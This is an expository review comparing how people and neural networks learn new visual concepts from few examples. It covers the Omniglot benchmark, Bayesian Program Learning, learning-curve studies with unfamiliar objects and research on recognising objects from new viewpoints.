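Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, reported that people may be able to learn up to 256 concepts from four examples. The study used aliens with eight features, such as a round body or a dashed left antenna. Each feature was either present or absent and had an invented name.

A learner can pick up at most eight features from four example aliens. A feature can be present or absent in each alien, which gives 2⁴ = 16 patterns, but a pattern and its opposite mark the same difference. If only the first alien has a dashed antenna, a word for "dashed" picks out that alien and a word for "solid" picks out the other three. A learner who doesn't know in advance which state the word refers to can't treat these as two separate features, so the 16 patterns give only eight features. Those eight can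 occur in 2⁸ = 256 combinations. In general, a learner can pick up at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ features from k examples, and the number of combinations is 2 raised to that power.

Of the 98 people in the analysis, 48 first went through the words one at a time, comparing the aliens that had each feature with those that didn't. On average, they worked out 65% of the meanings. One word, "yolm", applied to all four aliens, so people couldn't find its meaning by comparing aliens. But 23 of the 48 still worked out that it meant a solid tip on the right antenna, perhaps because other words referred to the tips of the other antennas.

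Everyone then labelled 30 aliens, with the four examples and their descriptions still on the screen. The people who had gone through the words one at a time could also see their notes. This group got all eight features right for about 40% of the aliens, compared with 20% for the others. Guessing would get all eight right for about one alien in 256, so both groups had learned something.

However, people learned up to eight words, not 256 names, and used them together, much as someone who knows "big", "red" and "striped" can describe a big red striped ball without having seen one. Nobody labelled all 256 combinations. Each feature a person fails to learn halves the number of combinations they can tell apart. Someone who learns 65% of eight features knows about five, which is enough to distinguish only 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

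A combination of this kind is also much simpler than a class such as Lauz. The eight features describe everything relevant about an alien, and most people already have words for "round", "dashed" and "solid". Once they know which features a combination includes, they have no further variation to learn. A person who sees one Lauz has no such list, and must find features that may have no names and judge how much each can change.

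A study could test less-than-one-shot learning on classes like these by breeding several families of digital embryos and showing people one member from only some of them. It could introduce the other families with descriptions such as "between a Lauz and a Puns, but with a deeper hollow". People would then sort several new members of every family, and a control group would do the same without the descriptions.

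## Recognising characters from unfamiliar alphabets

Characters from an unfamiliar script have more natural variety than the aliens in those experiments, which had a fixed list of features and, for most kinds, only one picture. Each character is a new class to anyone who can't read the script, and no two people draw it in quite the same way. Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, is one of the main tests of one-shot learning. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used it to compare people with several computer models.

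The characters came from an online encyclopedia of writing systems. Some belong to scripts in everyday use, such as Hebrew and Korean, and others to scripts invented for television, such as the one in *Futurama*. For each character, 20 online workers copied the printed form as accurately as they could with a mouse or trackpad, while the website recorded their movements. Each class therefore consists of 20 copies of the same printed form. Real letters vary more than this, since a printed "a" and a handwritten one can have quite different shapes, and readers have to learn that they are the same letter.

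### One trial of the original test

On each trial, a participant saw a drawing of one character above a grid of 20 different characters from the same alphabet, all in another person's handwriting. The participant had to find the same character in the grid. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Everything stayed in view, so the task didn't require memory.

Lake and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could start. Each person then did only one trial from each of ten alphabets, so they had little chance to get used to a script. They found out after every trial whether they had been right. The researchers also excluded the six best-known scripts, including Latin, Greek and Korean, so participants were unlikely to be able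 to read the characters already, though someone may have known one of the less common scripts.

People chose the wrong character on 4.5% of trials (18 of 400), so the true error rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 7%. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, call 4.5% an upper bound, because participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

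Some of the researchers' choices probably made the task easier. If an alphabet had more than 20 characters, they picked a set that was as varied as possible, and they used drawings by people whose versions were fairly typical. A simple method that used no knowledge of writing, and only centred two images and measured the distances between their inked points, got 61% of the trials right. People did much better, but the method's advantage over guessing was still about three-fifths of theirs.

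The neural networks of 2015 made more mistakes than people did. One network, trained to name 964 characters from 30 alphabets, had an error rate of 13.5% when researchers used its representations to compare new characters. A Siamese network, which processes two images with the same weights and judges whether they show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0%. A third model, which learned a library of reusable features, had an error rate of 34.8%, hardly better than comparing inked points. Bayesian Program Learning, which Lake and colleagues had designed for the task, had an error rate of 3.3%, or 13 mistakes in 400 trials. People made 18 mistakes, and the difference is too small to show that either was better.

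### How Bayesian Program Learning works

The model represents each character as a short program for drawing it. A program consists of strokes, which begin when the pen touches the paper and end when it lifts. Brief pauses divide a stroke into sub-strokes, such as the two straight lines of an "L". To generate a new character, the model sets the number of strokes and sub-strokes, then selects each sub-stroke from a library of 1,250 simple movements. Each selection depends on the previous sub-stroke, because some sequences, such as a right-angled turn, are common in writing.

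The program also specifies how the strokes fit together. A new stroke can start independently of earlier strokes, or it can start at the beginning, at the end or somewhere along one of them. The researchers estimated from the training characters that half of all strokes start somewhere along an earlier one and about a third start independently.

Running the program produces a drawing. Each run slightly changes the shape, size and position of the strokes, as a person's hand would, and then puts ink on a grid of 105 by 105 pixels. If ψ is the program, θ is the exact set of pen movements in one drawing and I is the resulting image, their joint probability is:

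P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

The first term measures how plausible the program is as a character, the second how plausible these movements are for that program, and the third how well the ink matches the image.

Most of the numbers behind these probabilities come from the 30 training alphabets. The researchers divided the recorded pen movements into about 55,000 sub-strokes and grouped similar ones to make the library. They also fitted programs to some characters, then refitted them to other people's drawings of the same characters to measure how much the drawings normally vary. During the test, the model gets only images and must infer the pen movements.

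To do this, the software thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and marks where the lines end or meet. It then traces the lines along many random routes, usually going as straight as possible at junctions. This gives up to 150 candidate programs. The software keeps the five best and adjusts them to fit the image more closely.

The final step is to compare two drawings by fitting the programs for one to the other. The strokes and their relations stay the same, but the details of the movements can change. Suppose the program for a "T" draws a horizontal bar and then a vertical stroke that starts halfway along it. Another person's "T" may have the vertical stroke slightly off centre, which is a small and quite probable change. Fitting the program to a "Γ" would require moving the vertical stroke to the left end of the bar. Copies of the same character rarely differ that much, so this match gets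 a low probability.

The software does the comparison in both directions. If I₁ is the drawing to identify and I₂ is a candidate from the grid, the score is:

log [P(I₁ | I₂) × P(I₂ | I₁) / P(I₂)]

The model chooses the candidate with the highest score. Dividing by P(I₂) corrects for drawings, such as a single straight line, that are probable whatever the other drawing looks like. By Bayes' rule, P(I₂ | I₁) / P(I₂) equals P(I₁ | I₂) / P(I₁), and P(I₁) is the same for every candidate. So if the probabilities were exact, including the second direction, P(I₁ | I₂), would never change which candidate scored highest. But they are approximate, because the software searches only a small number of programs, and using both directions worked better in pilot tests.

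### Which knowledge the model needed

Lake and colleagues disabled parts of the model to see what its success depended on. When it had to represent every character as one continuous stroke, its error rate rose from 3.3% to 14.0%. When they tripled the expected variation between drawings of the same character, the error rate rose to 11.0%. But removing the learned preferences for particular strokes, positions and relations raised the error rate only to 3.5%.

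The library of familiar strokes was therefore not very important for recognising new characters. The model did need to divide characters into parts. It also needed a good estimate of how much two drawings of the same character differ, which a single example can't provide.

Bayesian Program Learning needed relatively little experience with other characters. When Lake and colleagues retrained it on two different sets of five alphabets, its error rates were 4.3% and 4.0%. With the same reduced training, the network that had learned to name characters had error rates of 24.0% and 22.3%. The researchers had already built strokes, relations and the effects of ink into the model, whereas the network had to learn whatever it needed from the images.

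The same programs can also produce new drawings. In one experiment, judges saw nine human drawings of a character next to nine by the model and had to say which set came from the computer. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only three of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. Producing convincing drawings is a broader achievement than choosing from a grid, but it doesn't show that people recognise a character by working out how someone drew it. Networks that don't represent strokes explicitly have since reached similar recognition scores.

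### How later researchers changed the test

In 2016, Vinyals and colleagues tested their networks on characters chosen without regard to alphabet, so test characters could come from alphabets used in training. They also trained on 1,200 characters instead of 964 and rotated them by multiples of 90 degrees. Researchers who used this procedure counted each rotated version as a new character, which gave them 4,800 training classes. Many later studies followed this design, so their scores don't specifically measure how well networks recognise characters from unfamiliar alphabets.

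Mixing alphabets makes the task easier because characters from the same script often share a style. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati, 2017) describes telling apart characters from different scripts as much simpler than telling apart characters from the same one. For instance, if a grid contains one Braille character among 19 characters made of lines, anyone can match it to another Braille character just by noticing the dots, whereas in a grid of only Braille characters they would have to compare how the dots are arranged.

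*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for "True" One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) gives a clear measure of how much harder the task is when all the choices come from one alphabet, because its method has no background training that could differ between that test and the one with mixed alphabets. The method describes the ink in each drawing as a set of overlapping blobs, tries a few small shifts and rotations, and chooses the candidate with the best overlap. With 20 choices, its accuracy was 84.2% with mixed alphabets and 71.0% within one alphabet, so its error rate almost doubled.

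Larger training sets can make an even bigger difference. For their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network, which learns a representation for use with the prototype rule. Its error rate was 13.7% on the original test with the original 964 training characters. Adding rotated characters to the training set reduced this to 6.0% on the same test. The published error rate with mixed alphabets and 4,800 training characters was 4.0%. Most of the improvement from 13.7% to 4.0% therefore came from the extra training characters, and not from mixing the alphabets, which made the test easier.

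Researchers also augment the images by shifting, stretching or slanting them, so a network learns to ignore such changes. Lake and colleagues consider this reasonable, since human vision already tolerates many of these changes. They object more to adding thousands of rotated characters, because most people learn only one or a few alphabets.

These differences are easy to miss when a paper reports only "20-way, one-shot accuracy". *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026), for example, lists scores of 97.6% and 98.7% for two earlier networks, both higher than people's 95.5%. Polis and Ilin (2021) point out in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* that most published work on Omniglot uses mixed alphabets, so such scores can't be compared with the human one without knowing which test produced them.

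### Do networks now match people?

Networks have also reached human accuracy on the original test. In 2017, Shyam and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.5% within alphabets. Their network takes small samples from two drawings in turn, using what it has found so far to select the next spot. It then uses all 20 comparisons together to choose an answer. However, its training included rotated characters and distorted images.

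The best published result with the original training set appears to be from 2021, when Polis and Ilin trained a network to compare regions within each drawing and then between the two drawings, and to estimate the probability that both show the same character. Without augmentation, it was 97.5% accurate, making ten mistakes in the 400 trials, compared with 18 for people. This shows that the network matches people but not that it is better, because both made few mistakes and people had little reason to be careful.

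The same network got every trial right when it could also use the fact that the 20 test drawings in each set all showed different characters, which let it match drawings to examples by elimination. People couldn't do this because they did only one trial from each alphabet, so 97.5% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

The table gives error rates for tests within one alphabet. The error rate for people was 4.5%.

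| System | Trained on 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters | Trained on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | – | 4.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% |
| Network by Shyam and colleagues | – | 1.5%, with distorted images | – |
| Network by Polis and Ilin | 2.5% | 1.75% | 21.0% |

When trained on only five alphabets, the networks make many more errors than people. Adding rotated characters as artificial new classes reduced the error rate of Polis and Ilin's network from 21.0% to 4.9%, close to the human rate. This suggests that the network's main problem was having too few different classes to train on.

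Feinman and Lake (2020) tried to combine the two approaches in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*. They kept the idea of drawing characters stroke by stroke but used neural networks to learn which strokes go together and where they start. Their model had an error rate of 5.7% on the original test. It could also divide characters into strokes, draw new examples and invent new characters, whereas the networks in the table that perform as well as people only compare images.

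### What the human score measures

The participants knew a lot about writing, which they could apply to a script they had never seen. They were all literate, since they had to read the instructions to take part, and most literate adults have spent decades recognising letters in different fonts and handwriting. They know that a slant or a wobble rarely changes which letter it is, while an extra dot or a small hook often does.

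It is unclear how much of people's accuracy depends on practice with letters. Zou and Kurtz achieved 71.0% without background training, which suggests that a person who had never learned to read could also do fairly well, using general knowledge of lines and shapes. But Bayesian Program Learning made more than three times as many mistakes when its assumptions about how much handwriting varies were wrong. If people depend on similar assumptions, practice with letters could account for much of the difference between a decent score and 95.5%.

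In *One-shot Learning and Classification in Children*, Kosoy, Lake and Tenenbaum note that results from literate adults gave no direct evidence that people use earlier characters to learn new ones more easily, which presumably happens mostly in childhood. In *The Omniglot Jr. challenge*, Kosoy, Belyi, Snell and colleagues (2021) therefore introduced a set of Omniglot characters drawn by children aged three to six, to study whether a similar model would apply to people without years of practice.

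It is also unclear how much training a network should get for a fair comparison. Lake and colleagues argue that five alphabets are closer to human experience than 30, but counting alphabets leaves out most of what people have seen. Someone who knows only the Latin alphabet has read and written each letter thousands of times, while Omniglot has 20 drawings of each character. People have also spent their lives looking at things other than letters. The table therefore shows how networks perform with less training, but it can't show whether people need less experience than networks to reach the same accuracy.

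The human score is good evidence that people can recognise new classes after one example in a domain they know well, but weak evidence of how they would do with unfamiliar objects. Omniglot characters are flat, upright and on a blank background, so the test leaves out most of the changes that make objects hard to recognise. Researchers have studied changes in size and position separately, for instance by testing people who can't read Korean on Korean letters.

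Some of what people learn from reading would be misleading if applied to objects. Turning a "b" upside down makes it a "q", but a cup is still a cup when it is upside down. The enlarged Omniglot training sets treat a rotated character as a different class, as is right for letters. A network that learned this rule too well might not recognise a new object that had been turned on its side.

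## How fast people learn new objects with feedback, compared with networks

The Omniglot test gives people one example of each character, so it can't show how quickly they improve with more. A learning curve shows this by plotting accuracy against the number of pictures a person has already seen. Lee and DiCarlo measured 64 of these curves, one for each pair of unfamiliar objects, and found that people learned more from the first few pictures than any of 2,408 simple models built on neural networks. Huber and colleagues taught people and networks three classes of digital embryos and found that both learned about equally well from the same training. These results seem to conflict because the studies measured different stages of learning.

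### One picture and two keys

In Lee and DiCarlo's main experiment, people learned to tell two objects apart by pressing F or J, with feedback after every picture. Each pair had 100 trials, and about 50 of the 70 participants worked on each pair. Average accuracy rose from 65% on the second trial to about 75% after four pictures and 87% on the last trial.

The participants already knew how the task worked. Before the experiment, they had to tell elephants from bears with at least 85% accuracy, and they practised on four pairs of unfamiliar objects made with the same software. The instructions explained that each key stood for one object. Participants also earned a bonus for every correct answer.

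Everyone has to guess on the first trial. Because there are only two keys, being told either "right" or "wrong" then reveals which key goes with the object in the picture. The second picture is equally likely to show the same object or the other one. Someone who could always tell whether two pictures showed the same object would therefore score 100% on the second trial, even when it showed the object they hadn't seen yet.

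So the 65% mostly measures how well people can match two brief views. If people knew the answer on some trials and guessed on the rest, they would have known it on only 30% of trials (30% plus half of the remaining 70% is 65%).

The matching was difficult because each picture showed its object in a random pose, at a random size and against an unrelated background. People also didn't know yet how different the two objects would be, so a second picture that looked somewhat like the first could show either the same object from another angle or a similar object.

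More pictures help with both problems. After four pictures, there is a 1 in 8 chance that a person has seen just one of the two objects. The "four examples" are four pictures in total, about two of each object, so the 75% is closer to a two-shot score than a four-shot one.

The smooth rise in average accuracy doesn't show that each person improved smoothly. Someone may guess until they notice that one object has a hook, and then get nearly everything right. If people notice the hook at different times, their average will still rise gradually. Lee and DiCarlo acknowledge that averaging can hide such jumps.

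The online setting doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Lee and DiCarlo repeated 16 of the pairs with four people in a laboratory, using chin rests and calibrated screens. The pairs ranked in much the same order of difficulty as they had online, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### Models that learn only how to use a representation

Lee and DiCarlo tested an old idea that when adults learn new objects, their visual system stays the same and they learn only how to connect its output to the right response. Each of their models used a layer of a pretrained network as the visual system and a simple classifier that learned from feedback. They combined each of 344 layers, taken from 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with each of seven learning rules, which gave 2,408 models.

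As described earlier, the classifier uses its weights to work out a total for each possible answer and picks the highest. Here it has one list of weights for F and another for J. After the feedback, the model changes them as follows:

w ← w + βx

Here w is a key's list of weights, x is the representation of the picture and β is a single number that depends on the feedback. A positive β makes the model more likely to press that key for similar pictures, and a negative β makes it less likely. The seven rules differ only in how they calculate β. The square rule, for example, bases β on the difference between the reward the model received and the reward it predicted.

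For example, suppose a representation has two numbers and the weights start at zero. The first picture is (0.6, 0.2), and the model guesses F and is right. The predicted reward was 0 and the actual reward was 1, so β is 1 and the weights for F become (0.6, 0.2). If the next picture is (0.5, −0.4), the total for F is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.22. The total for J is still 0, so the model presses F. If this is right too, β is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, and the weights for F become about (0.99, −0.11).

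On the second trial, the model treats two pictures as showing the same object if the total is above zero. This happens roughly when both representations are on the same side of the zero point, which Lee and DiCarlo set at the average of pictures from the practice tasks. The size of β doesn't matter yet, because it changes the size of the total but not its sign. The model's second choice therefore depends mainly on whether the network gives similar representations to different views of one object.

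The representation mattered most over the whole experiment as well. The choice of layer explained 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models matched people, while the choice of rule explained less than 0.1%. Models that used later layers usually matched people more closely.

The seven rules were very similar, and Lee and DiCarlo tried only one learning rate for each, so this doesn't show that learning rules are unimportant in general. All seven add a multiple of the current picture's representation to the weights and then discard the picture, whereas a person might remember an earlier picture and reconsider it after a mistake. The simple learner that Demircan and colleagues used to predict people's choices comes closer to this, because it recalculates its weights from all the previous trials before each new one.

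### A slow start for the networks

The best 1% of the models predicted people's accuracy on a given pair and trial with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Even a perfect model would have been off by about 5 points, because each human accuracy figure came from only about 50 answers. These models also tended to do worse on the pairs that people found difficult.

All 2,408 models were less accurate than people over trials 1 to 5. Since the first trial is a guess for people and models alike, the difference must have come from trials 2 to 5. By trials 95 to 100, many models were as accurate as people or more so. Over all 100 trials, the best model averaged 88%, compared with 82% for people. Lee called the models' early shortfall minor but statistically significant in an abstract for a 2022 talk at MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

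Of the 22 people who completed all 64 pairs, five did much better than average and were reliably more accurate than the best model. Their average accuracy was 92%. These five were the best of a group that had chosen to do a lot of trials, and the model was the best of 2,408, so neither score is typical.

Practice could explain part of people's early lead. Someone who finished all 64 pairs had seen 6,400 pictures of objects made with the same software, and could have learned how such objects usually differ and which features to look for. The models started over with each pair, and their representations never changed. Lee and DiCarlo did not measure whether people improved from one pair to the next. Comparing people's early trials on their first few and last few pairs would show how much of the lead came from practice.

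Other parts of the design also put people at a disadvantage. A fifth of a second is too short for people to move their eyes to a useful detail in a picture. Some online participants probably also lost concentration at times. With longer viewing and fewer lapses, people might have outperformed these models by more.

### Why extra dimensions slow learning

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Rapid Visual Object Learning in Humans is Explainable by Low-Dimensional Image Representations* (2022), suggested that the networks learned slowly at first because their representations varied in too many ways. If two objects differ in only one direction of the representation, variation in all the other directions is a distraction, because a learner with few examples can't yet tell which variation matters.

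The earlier formula for the prototype rule shows why this would slow learning at the start but not at the end. With two classes 4 standard deviations apart and 50 dimensions, accuracy was about 72% after one example of each class. With 10 dimensions, it would be about 85%. After 50 examples of each class, it would be about 97% in both cases, because averaging many examples removes most of the irrelevant variation.

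Extra dimensions make learning harder only when they add variation of their own, so removing dimensions helps only if it also removes that variation.

Lee tested the idea by asking people how similar objects looked to each other and training new representations, with fewer dimensions, to match their answers. Models based on these representations predicted how well people learned several kinds of objects from a few examples. They also predicted some failures, in which people could not learn to tell apart two sets of objects that differed only along a dimension that the ordinary networks represented but the new models did not.

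The failures are the more convincing part of this result, because a network that was just better at vision would have no particular reason to fail where people fail. But the information in the new representations about which differences matter came from human judgements. The thesis therefore supports the view that people could learn quickly with a simple rule and a suitable representation, but it doesn't explain how people acquire that representation.

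The brain's representation also may not stay fixed. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three monkeys trained to identify eight objects, such as a car and an elephant, with three untrained ones. In the trained monkeys, the typical recording site in the inferior temporal cortex distinguished the objects 63% more strongly. A simple classifier also identified the objects more accurately from the trained monkeys' brain activity.

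The two groups were different animals, so some of this difference could have existed before the training. The monkeys also improved gradually over far more than 100 trials. The visual system could change slightly during long training while its representation stays nearly fixed during the few minutes it takes to learn one of Lee and DiCarlo's pairs.

### Giving people and networks the same lessons

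Comparisons between people and networks are often unfair because the two start with different knowledge, see different material or get different feedback. Huber and colleagues tried to match all three when they taught 12 people and six networks to sort digital embryos into Lauz, Puns and Eulf, the classes described earlier.

The 36 training pictures showed two views of six objects from each of three classes. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and chose one of the three class names. If they were wrong, the screen showed the right name. This was necessary because a network in this kind of training always gets the correct label, and with three options, "wrong" alone would have left people with two possibilities.

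After going through the training set, the people and networks each took a test with 51 new pictures and no feedback. Some pictures showed training objects from new angles, and others showed new objects from the same classes. Both groups repeated this for six rounds, with the same training pictures each time but a different test.

Huber and colleagues used networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so the networks started with some information about what things look like. They chose three older designs (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and a vision transformer). They added a new output for the three classes to each network and retrained it on the embryos, changing its existing weights too. They ran each network through the six rounds 20 separate times.

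The match was imperfect. ImageNet is a poor substitute for a lifetime of watching and handling objects, and Huber and colleagues say only that it makes the comparison somewhat fairer. People also saw 51 more embryos in each round of tests, and even without feedback they may have learned from these which shapes tend to go together, as happened in the dot-pattern experiments described earlier. The networks couldn't learn this way because their weights did not change during the tests.

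In the last round, people identified 75% of the new pictures correctly. The older networks averaged 75% in their best round and the newer ones 83%. Choosing each network's best round favoured the networks somewhat, because some of them got worse towards the end as they overfit the training pictures. On the training pictures, people scored 79% in the last round, while the older networks reached 92% and the newer ones 96%.

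The human scores come from only seven of the 12 people, because they exclude one person who started above chance and four who showed no clear improvement. Excluding people who didn't learn makes human learning look better. In the extreme case where those four stayed at 33%, the average for the 11 people who didn't start above chance would have been about 60% instead of 75%. The researchers excluded no network runs, even though the runs varied a lot.

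Excluding the other person could have had the opposite effect, because that person may have been unusually quick to learn. People got feedback during the 12 trials used to check for prior knowledge. In Lee and DiCarlo's experiment, most of the improvement had already happened by that point, although that task was easier.

### The generalisation lag

Huber and colleagues found a clear difference between people and networks when they compared accuracy on the training pictures with accuracy on new ones. They called the average difference the generalisation lag:

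lag = average of (training accuracy − test accuracy) over the rounds that count

A learner that in one round gets 90% of the training pictures and 70% of the new ones right has a lag of 0.20 for that round. The average lag excludes rounds before training accuracy was reliably above chance and rounds after test accuracy had started to fall.

People's lag was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The networks' lags were 0.048 for ConvNeXt, 0.107 for VGG-16, 0.122 for AlexNet, 0.178 for the vision transformer, 0.232 for ResNet-50 and 0.256 for EfficientNet. Networks that were bigger or better at ImageNet didn't consistently have smaller lags.

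Huber and colleagues concluded that people immediately learn something that applies to new pictures, while networks first learn details of the training pictures and only later learn what the members of a class have in common. The networks' scores fit this description, but people's lag may have been small because they couldn't memorise the pictures. The embryos look rather alike, and each picture was visible for only 0.3 seconds. If people don't recognise a picture from an earlier round, it is effectively new to them, so they will do equally well on the training pictures and the new ones.

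A small lag therefore does not always mean better learning. A learner that scores 60% on both the training pictures and new ones has no lag, but it knows less about the classes than one that scores 95% on the training pictures and 80% on new ones. In this experiment, the newer networks had larger lags than people but still identified more of the new pictures. *Contrasting learning dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024), a conference abstract about the same experiment, also reports that the networks followed people's progress well on test accuracy alone.

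The timing of the measurements may also hide a small lag. Training accuracy is averaged over a whole round, while the learner is still improving, but the test comes after the round. Someone who improves steadily from 50% to 60% during a round will average 55% in training and may then score 60% on the test. In the last round, people's training accuracy was 3.6 points above their test accuracy. The gap averaged only 0.2 points across rounds, so in at least one earlier round they must have done better on the new pictures than in training. The same bias affects the networks, so it can't explain why their lags were so much larger.

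An experimenter could test whether memory explains the difference by asking people which pictures they had seen before. If people recognised the training pictures easily and still had almost no lag, this would be much better evidence that they learn differently from these networks.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Huber and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and networks used the training pictures. For each round, they divided the gain in test accuracy by the number of training pictures. By this measure, people and both groups of networks were about equally efficient, which seems to contradict Lee and DiCarlo.

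However, the measure can't detect an advantage limited to the first few pictures, because the first test came after 36 pictures, 12 from each class. Lee and DiCarlo's participants needed only about six pictures to reach 90% of their eventual accuracy. If people also had an early lead with the embryos, it could have disappeared before the first test.

Averaging over all six rounds removes even more information, because the average depends only on where a learner starts and finishes. People went from an assumed 33% to 75%, a gain of about 0.2 percentage points for each of the 216 times they saw a training picture. Someone who reached 75% after six pictures and then stopped improving would have the same average gain as someone who improved steadily to 75% by the end.

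The studies also differed in what people and networks had to do:

| | Lee and DiCarlo | Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner had to tell apart | Two objects at a time | Three classes, each with many objects |
| Training pictures | 100 for each pair, none repeated | 36, each shown six times |
| Earliest separate score on new pictures | After one picture | After 36 pictures |
| What changed in the network | Only the weights of an added classifier | The network's own weights |
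| People in the comparison | 70, who had passed a test with elephants and bears | 7 of 12, after exclusions |

Retraining lets a network change its representation to suit the new classes, whereas Lee and DiCarlo's models had to use what their networks already represented. With one or two pictures, retraining may do more harm than good, for the reasons given earlier, but 36 pictures provide more data to learn from. Because the second study retrained its networks, it doesn't show how well a fixed network would have learned the embryos. Neither study shows how well a retrained network would do after a single picture.

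The human average of 75% comes from 357 answers by seven people, so its margin of error is at least 4 or 5 points in each direction. The study can rule out a very large difference between people and the older networks after six rounds, but not a modest one.

It can therefore be true both that people learned faster than the fixed networks from the first few pictures and that retrained networks caught up with people or passed them after dozens of pictures. The data from Huber and colleagues could provide a rough check. Every training picture is new in the first round, so the answers from that round form an early learning curve. With seven to 12 people, only a large difference would show up, but the experiment would be easy to repeat online with more people.

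### What newer networks might change

The networks in both studies are old, and all of them were trained on ImageNet, so their slow start is no evidence that current networks would also start slowly. Researchers can test this without recruiting anyone, because Lee and DiCarlo released their data, and the 2026 version of *hobj*, a free software package on PyPI, can run the same learning rules on representations from any network. The package includes about 18,000 pictures. There appear to be no published scores for newer networks on this benchmark or on the embryos.

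Recent work with other tasks suggests what might help networks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested them on a task in which people see several pictures at once and find the object that differs from the others. DINOv2, the best of the standard image networks, was half as accurate as people when the researchers compared its representations directly. VGGT, a network trained on sets of pictures of the same scene from different positions, was about as accurate as people.

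The odd-one-out task and the second trial in Lee and DiCarlo's experiment both require telling whether different views show the same object. A network trained like VGGT might therefore do much better after one picture. But in the odd-one-out task, the pictures stay in view together and VGGT can compare them directly. Lee and DiCarlo's benchmark requires a separate representation of each picture, so VGGT's success may not carry over.

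Demircan and colleagues tested newer networks on feedback tasks from *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), which used photographs of familiar things. In one task, people saw two pictures at a time and chose the one they thought would earn a bigger reward. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as which object was more metallic. After the networks practiced learning many concepts, the representations of DINOv3 and MAE predicted people's choices better. The practice made no clear difference for SigLIP2 and CLIP, which had learned from pictures with captions.

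Like the results of the sorting task described earlier, these results don't show whether a network learns as fast as people. People also have no familiar concept, such as metal, to find in Lee and DiCarlo's objects, so they must learn what each object looks like from the pictures.

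## Recognising a new object after a change of view, size or position

Lee and DiCarlo varied the object's pose, size, position and background together in every picture, so their learning curves can't show which of these changes made learning hard. This question matters most when people have seen only one picture, because they must then work out how the object would look from other viewpoints. After seeing it from many sides, they will probably have seen a view that resembles the next one.

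If an object turns around a vertical axis and each picture shows it at a random angle, the next view is on average 180°/(K + 1) away from the nearest of K earlier pictures. That is 90° after one picture, 36° after four and less than 2° after 99. A learner who can recognise the object only after small rotations will therefore do badly after one picture and well after a hundred.

Some changes are harder than others because they alter the image more. Moving an object across a picture, turning the picture on the page or shrinking the object keeps its proportions, although shrinking loses fine detail. Turning the object in depth changes its proportions. A 10 cm rod that lies across the line of sight looks about 5.4 cm long after a turn of 57° (10 × cos 57°). Turning in depth also hides some surfaces and reveals others, and a learner who has never seen the back of an object can only guess at it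 from similar things.

### The dispute over viewpoint

In the 1990s, psychologists disagreed about how people recognise an object after it has turned in depth. One group thought people store particular views and compare new images with them. The other thought people describe an object by its parts, in terms that stay the same from most angles.

Much of the evidence for stored views came from experiments with bent wires. In *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994) describe a 1992 experiment in which people learned a computer-generated wire from two viewpoints 75° apart. The wire rocked 15° either way at each viewpoint, so people saw it from a range of angles. They then saw still pictures of this wire and similar ones, and had to say whether each showed the wire they had learned.

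When the two learned viewpoints lay on the same horizontal circle, people made errors on 9.4% of the views between them, 17.8% of the views further along that circle, and 26.9% of the views above or below it. Closeness must explain part of this pattern, since every view between the learned viewpoints was within 37.5° of one of them. Direction also mattered. When the learned viewpoints lay one above the other, the error rates were 17.9% for views between them, 35.1% for views further along the vertical circle, and 21.7% for views to the side. People apparently coped better with sideways turns, perhaps because they walk around objects more often than they look at them from above and below.

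A simple model of stored views reproduced the main pattern. If a new image is at distance dᵢ from stored view i, the model adds up a contribution from each view:

match = Σ cᵢ × exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here cᵢ is the weight of each view, and σ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. The model accepts the image if the match exceeds a threshold. If every weight is 1, an image at distance σ from each of two stored views scores 1.21. With only one stored view, the same image scores 0.61, and an image twice as far away scores 0.14. On this account, learning from one picture is difficult because only one stored view contributes to the match.

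Irving Biederman, who led the other side, thought that people describe objects as arrangements of simple parts, which he called geons. Geons differ in what psychologists call nonaccidental properties, which stay the same through most rotations, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. Metric properties, such as length and the angle between two parts, look different from each viewpoint.

In 1993 Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein replaced the middle segment of each of ten bent wires with a distinctive part. People saw one wire and then had to pick it out at rotations of up to 60°. A 60° rotation slowed their responses by about 12 milliseconds. Critics replied that people who knew the set of alternatives could just look for the distinctive part.

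Biederman and Bar (1999), in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, used a task in which people couldn't know what to look for. They saw an unfamiliar two-part object for 0.4 seconds, a patch of visual clutter for half a second, and then a second object for 0.3 seconds, always in a different place on the screen. They had to say whether the two objects were the same. Objects that differed did so in a single property of one part or of how the parts joined. The researchers chose metric and nonaccidental differences that people missed equally often, about 20% of the time, when the objects faced the same way.

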